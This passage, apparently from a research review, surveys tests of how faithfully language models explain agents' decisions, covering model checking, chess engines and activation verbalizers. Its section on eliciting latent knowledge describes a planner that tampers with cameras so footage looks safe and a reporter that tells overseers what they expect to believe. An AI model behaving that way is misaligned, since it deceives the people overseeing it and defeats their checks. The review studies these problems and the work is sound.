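People or language models graded most of the explanations so far, and a grader may share the overseer's assumptions. When researchers can write down a task in full, software can compute the right answers instead. Dennis Gross and Helge Spieker do this in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They use probabilistic model checking, which researchers developed in the 1980s to verify randomised algorithms. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), engineers have since used it on Bluetooth, airbags and spacecraft.

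### How software computes the answers

A model checker starts from a Markov decision process and a goal. For each state s, it computes V(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve from there. A goal state has a value of 1, and a *dead end*, from which the goal is out of reach, has a value of 0. The other values follow from two equations:

Q(s, a) = sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) over all next states s′

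V(s) = highest Q(s, a) among the available actions

Here Q(s, a) is the chance of success if the agent takes action a now and makes the best possible choices afterwards. The action values in the medic example were instead based on the agent following its own policy.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a toy model with two treatments. With the first, the patient recovers at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise enters a second stage, where the chance of survival is 0.8. With the second, the patient reaches that stage with probability 0.4 and otherwise dies. The overall chance of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with the first treatment and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with the second. A model checker computes these probabilities directly, with only small numerical errors, whereas a simulation would only estimate them.

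### What the language models had to answer

Gross and Spieker used seven environments:

- Frozen Lake: cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole.
- Wolf, goat and cabbage: ferry all three across a river without leaving an unsafe pair alone.
- Water Jug: measure out a target volume in a limited number of moves.
- Transporter: collect and deliver an item when movements sometimes go wrong.
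- Stock Market: reach a target portfolio value without going bankrupt.
- Job Shop: finish jobs of uncertain length before a deadline.
- Dam: keep a reservoir at a safe level while meeting demand.

Each prompt described the environment in words, along with the state or states in question, and required a short answer in a fixed format. The researchers also selected cases they expected to be hard:

| Question | Right answer | What made a case hard |
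| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is success from this state? | V(s) | V(s) is close to 0.5 |
| Which action is best? | Any action with the highest Q | Few actions tie for best |
| Which action is worst? | Any action with the lowest Q | Few actions tie for worst |
| How do the actions rank? | The order of their Q values | Two neighbouring values are close |
| Which of two states is more promising? | The one with the higher V | The two values are close |
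| Which of two states is safer? | The one with the lower unavoidable risk | The two risks are close |
| Does this group of states contain a dead end? | Yes, if V = 0 for any of them | There is none, but one state has a very low V |

Three more questions concerned bottlenecks, which are states that every successful attempt must pass through. Only Frozen Lake and the river puzzle have any.

These are the average scores. The researchers give most of them directly, and the other two follow from their results for each environment:

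| Source of answers | Hard cases | Randomly chosen cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The two larger models clearly beat random answers, but their scores varied between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 in the river puzzle and 0.98 in Water Jug, but only 0.59 in Job Shop. The first two are famous puzzles with published solutions, so Qwen3.5 may have memorized some of the answers. They also involve no chance, which makes it easier to work out the consequences of a move.

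Scores were lowest on questions about whether a group of states contained a dead end (0.59 on average) and which action was worst (0.60). Random answers to the yes-or-no question about dead ends would be right half the time, so 0.59 is a poor result.

Choosing hard cases made little difference to the two larger models' scores. Gross and Spieker compared hard and random cases for every combination of question, environment and source of answers. The score was lower on the hard cases in 75 of the 220 comparisons and higher in 61, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the random answers, it was lower in 48 and higher in 42. The selection did remove some questions that were easy to guess. In Transporter, for example, random answers named a best action 90% of the time in randomly chosen states but only 20% in the hard ones.

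The samples were small, with a target of 20 states per type of question and one answer to each. A score of 0.70 on 20 questions has a standard error of about ten percentage points. In four environments, every score for picking the safer or more promising state was exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers, which suggests that there was only one question of each type. These scores had the same weight as the others in the averages.

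The scores for estimating the probability of success are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, an answer is correct only if it equals V(s), but random answers scored 0.45 to 0.75 on the hard cases, so close answers probably earned partial credit. In Job Shop and Dam, no language model beat random answers on the hard cases of this question.

### Right about the task, wrong about the agent

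The test compares M_overseer with the environment, and none of its questions involves a particular agent. Gross and Spieker state that it measures faithfulness to optimal behaviour. An overseer could answer every question correctly and still misdescribe an agent whose model differs from the environment.

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel by one of two routes. Route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.8. The agent has learned the right value for B but a value of only 0.5 for A, so it takes B.

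One overseer knows the true odds and assumes that the agent does too, so it calls the choice a slip. Another assumes that the agent chose correctly and explains that B is safer. The model checker would show that the first overseer is right about the best route and the second is wrong. But both explanations are false, because the agent chose B based on the value it had learned for A.

Now suppose that the state displays the odds for B, and they drop to 0.6:

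| | Value of A | Choice when B is 0.8 | Choice when B is 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | 0.5 | B | B |
| "It was a slip" | 0.9 | A, apart from slips | A, apart from slips |
| "B is safer" | Below 0.8 | B | Depends on the value of A |

The slip account predicts a switch to A, but the agent stays on B. How much this counts against the account depends on how often the agent slips. One common assumption is that slips become rarer as the difference in value grows:

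P(B) = e^(10b) / (e^(10a) + e^(10b))

where a and b are the values the agent assigns to the two routes, and 10 sets how reliably it picks the better one. When B is at 0.8, the agent takes it with probability 0.27 if it knows the true odds for A and 0.95 if it has learned 0.5, a ratio of about 3.5. When B is at 0.6, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.73, so the same choice is now about 15 times as likely under the learned value. The experimenter could keep lowering the odds for B until the agent switched, which would happen at around 0.5 and reveal what it had learned about A.

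Gross and Spieker argue that a language model that fails their questions about an environment cannot faithfully explain any policy in it. An overseer with access to the agent's learned values is an exception, because it could report them without knowing the true odds, though it couldn't tell the reader that the agent had made a mistake. An overseer without that access has to infer the agent's reasons from what its actions lead to. Most overseers therefore need to know the task to give a faithful account, but knowing it isn't enough.

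People also act on mistaken models. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had 12 people play Lunar Lander. The players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers searched for physics under which the players' actions would have been close to optimal, and found a version of the game that ran more slowly. Their assistant used this version to infer where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would get there in the real game. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

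In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues also tried to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. A standard method got the rewards wrong when it assumed that the agent knew the true rules, but inferred the rewards accurately when given the agent's mistaken rules. The researchers had inferred those mistaken rules from the agent's behaviour on other tasks. The goals of those tasks had to be known, and several tasks were preferable to one, because with only one an observer can explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

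### Grading claims about one policy

Gross and Spieker note that questions about a fixed policy π would fit the same scheme, though they did not test any. Once the policy determines the action in each state, only chance remains, and the task becomes a *Markov chain*. The probability of success from each state then follows from

V_π(s) = sum of P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V_π(s′) over all next states s′

For the agent with the parcel, the answer is an 80% success rate, compared with 90% for the best policy. An overseer that claimed the agent succeeds 90% of the time would be wrong, even though that rate is possible.

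*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained networks to a model checker. Gross (2026) later used the tool to check a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. The full model has about 1.7 million states, but only 5,209 of them mattered for checking whether the network's policy would run out of stock. The policy had a 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps, while the best possible policy had almost none.

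Results like these could settle specific claims. In about half of this policy's shortages, the stock had never fallen below five units before it ran out. An overseer would therefore be wrong to say that stocks always run low first, which would give staff time to react.

Measuring how often a policy agrees with the best one is a poor substitute for such checks. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models write the weights of small networks directly. In one run, a round of corrections raised the share of states where the network chose an optimal action to 98.4%, but the network no longer met a safety requirement about its fuel reserve.

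A test of overseers could compare agents with the same task, like the three that had to unlock a door. Suppose a second parcel agent has learned the true value of A. When the odds for B drop to 0.6, the first agent still chooses B and the second chooses A. An overseer that relies only on its knowledge of the task can be right about only one of them. To be right about both, it also needs evidence about each policy, such as a log in which the odds for B vary.

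However, the Markov chain contains the true odds, not the agent's learned value of 0.5. Discussing the platelet policy, Gross likewise notes that checking shows what a policy does but not why. The tool can help investigate why by disconnecting one of the network's inputs and recomputing the probabilities.

In the sepsis study, Gross did this for a policy trained on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in that model. In 93.4% of states, the most important of its 47 inputs was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. An overseer with medical knowledge would probably say instead that the policy responds to the patient's condition. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, which could fail for patients whose past treatment is a poor guide to their condition.

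That explanation also needs testing. The model has only 716 clinical states, each with a fixed set of measurements, so the network could be using the previous dose mainly to recognise which state it is in. If so, it would perform just as well in the model without following any rule about continuing treatment. An experimenter could change only the previous dose and see whether the next dose rises and falls with it.

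A claim can be graded against exact answers only if it is stated precisely. Gross and Spieker's language models named actions, states and probabilities but never wrote an explanation. If an overseer wrote that the sepsis policy "treats cautiously", someone would have to decide which doses count as cautious before a model checker could test the claim.

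## Explaining the moves of a chess engine

A model checker can compute exact answers for a 4 × 4 grid, but chess has far too many positions for this. The nearest substitute is a chess engine, a program that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. Engines have long played better than any human, and researchers treat their scores as close enough to the truth. An engine outputs a move, a score and the moves it predicts will follow, but no reasons for the move.

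The agent and the overseer work from the same rules of chess, so M_agent and M_overseer differ mainly in how they evaluate positions. In search and rescue, GPT-4 could have worked out a sensible move without help, but a chess engine is much stronger than its overseer. An overseer that uses its own model instead of the engine's will therefore explain a move as a weaker player would. The engine may also use ideas that players have no words for.

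### Commentary guided by an engine's concepts

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to combine the two kinds of system in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*. They began with 21 concepts that an older engine, Stockfish 8, can score, such as material (the total value of a side's pieces) and king safety. For each concept, they looked for a pattern inside Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, that separated positions where the concept was strong from positions where it was weak. To explain a move, their system identified the concepts that changed most when the move was played and gave them to GPT-4o, along with the engine's evaluation.

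Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness averaged 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 when it also had the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it had the concepts as well. Comments people had written on a chess forum scored 0.62. The concepts mainly reduced simple mistakes. The rate of errors about illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20, but the rate of errors about long-term advantages stayed at 0.28.

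Part of the evidence came from M_agent, since the system read the concepts from the engine's network. But a move can change a concept that was not the reason for the move. The list of concepts was also limited to those Stockfish 8 could score. Kim and colleagues had to leave out even common ideas such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, because they had too few labelled examples.

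### Checking commentary one claim at a time

Kim and colleagues also built an automatic grader, a language model that scores commentary with the help of an engine's evaluation. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, found that this grader could be badly wrong. It gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent comment in which two of the three main claims were false. Of 451 comments with errors in at least half of their checkable details, it rated a third as highly relevant.

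Their alternative splits a comment into single claims, and each claim into details that chess software can check. In one example, a comment praises a queen move to the square e4 for three reasons: it puts the queen in the centre, attacks a bishop on b4, and prepares an advance along the e-file, the column the queen stands on. The software confirms that the queen is in the centre, but the queen doesn't attack b4 from there, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Only one of the three details is true, so the whole claim counts as false.

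The researchers tested six language models on 325 moves. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable details wrong, and the other models got between 10.0% and 55.5% wrong. When GPT-5.4 could use chess tools while writing, its error rate fell to 9.2%. The tools helped it even more in judging the moves. Without them, it usually failed to notice when the move it was explaining was a mistake.

A comment could be accurate and still miss important points. The best model mentioned only 58.3% of the ideas in expert commentary on the same moves, and GPT-5.4 mentioned about 44% with or without tools.

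The checks are also better at finding errors than at confirming that a claim is true. Four players reviewed 50 of the verdicts and agreed with 83–94% of the error verdicts, but with only 14–57% of the no-error verdicts. The accuracy figures also exclude purely strategic claims, which software can't check, though readers often want these explained most. Even a true claim may not give the engine's reason for a move. The queen does stand in the centre on e4, but the engine could have moved it there for another reason.

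### Explanations as true-or-false tests

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether a reason for a move still holds in positions the overseer has not seen. The agent is Stockfish 18, the strongest engine at the time. The overseer has to find something that becomes true after the engine's preferred move but not after a weaker one. It writes this as a *motif*, a short program that returns true or false for any board.

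The test uses 100 positions from games between masters. Scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In each position, the best move gives the player an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, which is roughly a 57–61% chance of winning, and the alternative loses that advantage. Stockfish then plays on from both moves in several ways until it reaches quiet positions, with no check and no obvious capture to come. This produces three groups:

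- **Positives** follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- **Negatives** follow the weaker move.
- **Nearby negatives** start out like positives, but near the end the player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

A nearby negative can look almost identical to a positive because the two lines of play differ only in each side's last move.

The overseer sees four positives and four negatives. Software then runs its motif on 24 hidden positions, eight from each group, and calculates

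score = lowest of the three groups' accuracies.

One of the paper's examples shows why the third group matters. The best move is a pawn capture on d4, and the second-best is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positive position and false in the negative one. But it is also true in the nearby negative, where the pawn is still on d6 and the advantage has gone. If the motif behaves in the same way on all 24 hidden positions, the result is:

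| Hidden positions | Right answer | Motif's answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 positives | True | True | 100% |
| 8 negatives | False | False | 100% |
| 8 nearby negatives | False | True | 0% |

The score is 0%. It would have been 100% without the nearby negatives, even though a pawn on d6 explains little about why one side is better.

Language models often produced motifs like this when asked directly. One by Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. One by Opus 5 checked that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Both fitted the boards the models had seen, but they scored zero because they were also true of every nearby negative. GPT-5.5 produced a better motif, which required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king and scored 87.5%.

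### Finding the concepts first

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the language model build up a set of general motifs before it explains any particular move:

1. The language model proposes a motif.
2. Software runs the motif on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones.
3. The software keeps the motif if it is true more often in winning positions, by over one percentage point, and does not largely duplicate a better one.
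4. The language model sees the result and proposes another motif, for 100 rounds in total.

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. To explain a particular move, the method multiplies each motif's difference by how well the motif fits the eight boards shown, then selects the three motifs with the highest products.

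| Language model | Score when asked directly | Score with BinProp | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 22.0 to 31.1 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 21.0 to 27.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 13.2 to 20.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.7 to 21.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 8.9 to 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | −0.4 to 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 10.5 to 18.4 |
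| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 4.0 to 10.3 |

The gain is clear for every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same method raised all eight models' scores in Go and shogi, and seven of the eight in draughts, where Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

These percentages average each motif's lowest accuracy across three groups of positions, so they are not the share of explanations that were right. A program that tossed a coin for each position would average about 35%, which is higher than any score in the table. It would be right about half the time in each group, and its lowest accuracy would usually be somewhat below half. Real motifs probably do worse because the positions within a group look alike, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about all of them and scores zero. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good an explanation is.

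It is also unclear which parts of BinProp produce the gain. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed each motif independently, with no feedback on earlier ones. Checking motifs against the eight boards clearly mattered. Qwen3.5 scored 1.6% when the researchers ranked its motifs only by how well they separated winning from losing positions, and 17.8% when they added this check. Without those boards, the method cannot connect its general ideas about chess to the move in question.

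### Whether the motifs are the engine's reasons

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is consistent with no preference. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but the interval was wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%.

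The players judged text, but the generalization scores apply only to the programs. After choosing a motif, the system records which facts about the board made it true, and GPT-5.6 Sol turns those facts into sentences. One explanation built this way is based on White's bishop and queen attacking three squares near Black's king, while Black has no similar attack. Software checks details in the sentences, such as where the pieces stand.

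Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Any engine that gave these positions the same scores would get the same explanations, however it calculated those scores. The motifs come from the language model's knowledge of chess, and so from M_overseer. M_agent determines which motifs are kept, through Stockfish's scores for the positions. The result is a surrogate for those scores, made of motifs that the language model could already express.

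Some evidence suggests that the score is a useful surrogate. The researchers built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had them choose between continuations. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. An experimenter could get closer to the engine's reasons by editing the board. If an explanation credits a bishop's attack near the king, the experimenter could block that attack, change as little else as possible, and see how far Stockfish's score for the position falls.

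Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, judge an explanation by whether someone can play well with it. Their language model writes a plan from Stockfish's best moves against up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's turns. Another language model then uses the plan to play the position. The test tries several replies by the opponent and continues with the one the player handles worst, so a plan that covers only the most likely replies can fail.

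The written plans improved play, but usually by less than the raw list of moves did, so putting the strategy into words lost some information. Naming concepts such as "fork" typically helped little, because a concept doesn't specify a move. Press and Golubev adapted this method to their own test, where it scored only 2.4%. That score is weak evidence against the method, since a plan for answering the opponent's moves isn't meant to sort positions into good and bad.

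### When no existing word fits

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess ideas in the network of AlphaZero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, without human games. But an engine may also have ideas that no player has named, and an overseer that must explain them in familiar terms will replace them with the nearest familiar ones.

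BinProp can partly avoid this, because a program can define a concept that has no name. GLM-5.2, for instance, wrote a motif that counts material only on the 16 central squares and requires a two-point lead there. But many motifs, including 19 of Fable 5's 20, combined several ideas, so they can be true for different reasons in different positions. BinProp also has no output for cases where the right concept is missing. If no motif fitted at least half of the boards shown, the researchers still scored the highest-ranked one.

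*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that can report this. The agent's model can be a neural network or a simulator that no one can read, as long as the system can try out actions in it. The user supplies the vocabulary as a list of concepts, with examples of situations where each is present or absent, and the system trains a classifier to recognise each concept.

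The user then asks why the agent didn't do something else, such as why the character in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The system looks for a concept that walking left requires but that is missing in this situation. It lists every missing concept, then samples similar situations in the agent's model. Each time walking left succeeds without one of these concepts, the system removes that concept from the list. Only "no skull on the left" remains, so the system explains that the character can't walk left because this condition is false.

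If the list becomes empty, the system signals that the user's vocabulary is incomplete. The researchers describe the method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the reader's model starts out empty.

A concept can also survive by luck, especially if it is nearly always present. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate how confident the system should be. In the simplest case, with even odds at the start, perfect classifiers and independent samples, the formula is

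P(the action requires the concept) = 1 / (1 + pⁿ)

where p is the share of all situations in which the concept is present, and n is the number of successful actions sampled, all with the concept present. If the concept is present in half of all situations, ten successes give a probability of 0.999. If it is present in 99% of them, ten successes give only 0.525. In one of the tests, the system found the right concept but gave it a probability of only about 0.51, because the concept was so common.

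The system found the right explanation in every test case. In a box-pushing puzzle, participants who received its explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw highlighted regions of the image instead. But the list of concepts always included a suitable one. If the real reason is missing from the list and some other concept happens to accompany every success, the list won't become empty, and the system may offer that concept instead. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from users' own concepts can easily reinforce their confirmation bias. In chess, users would also have to think of the relevant concepts, which is hardest when the engine's move depends on something they don't know.

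Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did without words. They compared AlphaZero's internal activations along the line of play it chose and along weaker lines it had considered, and looked for a vector v, as simple as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the list of activations in the chosen line and z⁻ the list in a weaker one. A vector that satisfies this condition represents something that the chosen line has more of. The researchers treated it as a candidate concept.

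The researchers next tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from example positions, and removed the 97.6% that failed. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Finally, they tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

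| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The apparently wasted move prepares a queen sacrifice several moves later. White is better after the sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved. A comment that the bishop "develops naturally on e3" would be true of the final position but leave out the reason for the detour.

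All four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but the study was very small and had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the first may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues also raise.

The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts for their readers, for example as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. They acknowledge that such descriptions may miss part of the idea, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Teaching by example avoids choosing the wrong word but leaves the interpretation to the learner. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle may have learned its concept, or may have formed a different idea that leads to the same move.

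## Putting a network's activations into words

Schut and colleagues found concepts inside AlphaZero's network and taught them to grandmasters without naming them. Other researchers have a language model, called a *verbalizer*, put a network's contents into words. The verbalizer is the overseer, and the agent is usually a language model too. Because the verbalizer receives numbers copied from inside the agent, it may have to guess less about the agent's reasons than an overseer that has only a log. But it also has knowledge of its own, which it may still project onto the agent.

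### How a verbalizer receives an activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. Together, these numbers carry information about the text so far and what may come next, but none of them has a label.

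In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers run the agent on a text and copy one activation, usually the last token's. They then give the verbalizer an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", and overwrite one of its activations with the copied one. The verbalizer completes the sentence as if it had computed that activation itself. This needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the agent. If the two models differ, researchers first have to fit a mapping from the agent's activations to the verbalizer's.

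Latent interpretation tuning copies the activations of all the tokens at one layer and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The researchers already know the answers to these questions. For example, they might instruct the agent to be formal, then ask the verbalizer about the agent's tone.

### What a faithful translation preserves

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) worked out what it would mean to translate such numbers correctly. It studied pairs of networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars approach a crossing, unable to see each other. The researchers wanted to match each message with an English phrase, but they had no examples of the same message in both languages.

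Their solution was to compare what a listener would conclude. By Bayes' rule, a listener who receives a message z believes that the sender is in situation x with probability

β(x | z) ∝ P(z | x) × P(x)

where P(z | x) is how often the sender uses that message in that situation. (The full version also takes account of what the listener can see.) A message z′ is a good translation of z if it leads to the same beliefs. The measure of how far it falls short is

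q(z, z′) = average of Σ β(x | z) × log( β(x | z) / β(x | z′) )

where the sum covers all situations and the average covers the contexts in which the messages might occur. A perfect translation has q = 0.

In one of their examples, a sender sees one of three shapes, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. The sender's language has a word for each shape, while the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" covers a large hexagon and a small shape. "Few" covers only one shape, which is large. There are two ways to translate "hexagon":

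- "Many" leaves the listener undecided between two shapes, so q = log(1/0.5), about 0.69. The listener may pull the wrong lever.
- "Few" rules out the hexagon, so q is infinite. But the listener always pulls the right lever.

Andreas and colleagues prefer "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about the system. They also prove that accurate beliefs limit how much a translation can reduce performance. If q is at most D and rewards range from 0 to 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. For D = 0.02, this limit is 0.2. For the hexagon, it is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

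A description of an activation is faithful by this standard if it gives the reader the same beliefs about the agent as reading the activation directly would. Andreas and colleagues could calculate q because they could observe each sender's situation. Researchers studying a language model can see its input text, but not what it has learned or concluded.

### Translating the network or simulating the trainer

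In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that uses it to find actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine whatever has really happened. The network may contain information about the tampering, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a way to extract it.

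An obvious approach is to train a *reporter* to answer questions using the network's activations. Suppose cameras guard a diamond. People label examples they understand, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these examples: a *direct translator*, which reports what the network has computed about the diamond, and a *human simulator*, which reports its prediction of what a person watching the footage would believe.

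| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Trainer's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in place, camera working | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond taken in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond taken, camera showing a fake image | Gone | Safe | Safe |

The first two rows don't favour either reporter in training. The reporters disagree on the third, but the trainer can't label it correctly, so including it in the training data would penalise the translator.

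Favouring reporters whose answers depend strongly on the activations could fail, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. A reporter could use the activations as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary with the activations without translating them.

Latent interpretation tuning has a similar weakness. If the text is enough to answer the training questions, a verbalizer could learn to recover the text from the activations and work out the answers itself.

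### Testing whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that put a model's activations into words convey *privileged information*, which someone can get by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting it.

They started with a test that earlier work had used. The agent reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same language model the text and the question, with no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of question:

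| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The text-only baseline matched or beat both methods on average, although tuning did better on a few kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence of privileged information. The agent and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so both would have had the same facts about currencies.

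A verbalizer isn't given the text, but it may be able to recover it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. With Llama, this method also averaged 64%. So a verbalizer could get its score by recovering the agent's prompt from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

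To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers then invented people whom neither had encountered. They wrote biographies of and interviews with 72 people, each with six traits such as a country and a favourite food, and trained the agent on them. The agent then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to state the person's traits. This test, PersonaQA, has three versions:

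| | Traits fit the name | Traits shuffled | Everything invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country and favourite sport | Pakistan, cricket | France, skiing | Veloria, Zephyrball |
| Right country, tuned verbalizer | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Right country, Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Right country, text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |

In the first version, a language model can guess that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan without any access to the agent, so the 72% score on that version alone does not prove that the verbalizer was reading the agent's memory. Shuffling the traits makes the name useless as a clue, but a verbalizer can still get some answers right by guessing common ones. The invented version also prevents this.

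When the verbalizer received activations from the agent trained on shuffled traits, its answers matched the original traits better than the ones the agent had learned. The answers came from the verbalizer's own associations with each name, which is a very direct form of projection.

Patchscopes still got 24% of favourite sports and 27% of favourite board games right in the shuffled version. The researchers attribute these scores to extra guesses, since Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and they counted a question as correct if any answer was right.

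A score of zero in the invented version is harder to interpret. The agent had learned the facts, since it recalled 50–92% of them, depending on the trait, when prompted directly. But it may not have retrieved them while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna", in which case those activations contained little information about them. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per trait, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, was right only 18–38% of the time.

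Reversing the roles avoids this problem, because the agent then has no knowledge of the invented facts for its activations to preserve. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on those facts and used as the agent an ordinary Llama that had never seen them. A faithful verbalizer would therefore score zero. The tuned verbalizer gave the answer that matched the invented facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the trait, and Patchscopes did so 24–50% of the time.

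In the follow-up with ten possible answers, the tuned verbalizer scored 15–33% when both models had learned about the invented world. Those questions were about people who weren't in the verbalizer's training data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the verbalizer scored no lower when the agent had learned nothing about that world.

The experiments used models with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and mostly tested question answering, though Li and colleagues report the same trends on other tasks. A larger verbalizer might read activations better, but it would also have more knowledge of its own to project. Li and colleagues suggest a further test on inputs to which the two models respond differently (disagreement cases), to see whether the verbalizer switches to the agent's answer when it receives the agent's activations.

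### Training on more varied questions

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of these results by training verbalizers on about a million examples. The examples included questions about the agent's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of predicting the words before or after an activation.

They rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where more varied training made no clear difference. The verbalizers had never seen the biographies, so their correct answers came either from the activations or from guessing. The untrained verbalizer's 5% gives a rough idea of how often guessing would be right.

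Another test used 20 agents, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the agent's internals.

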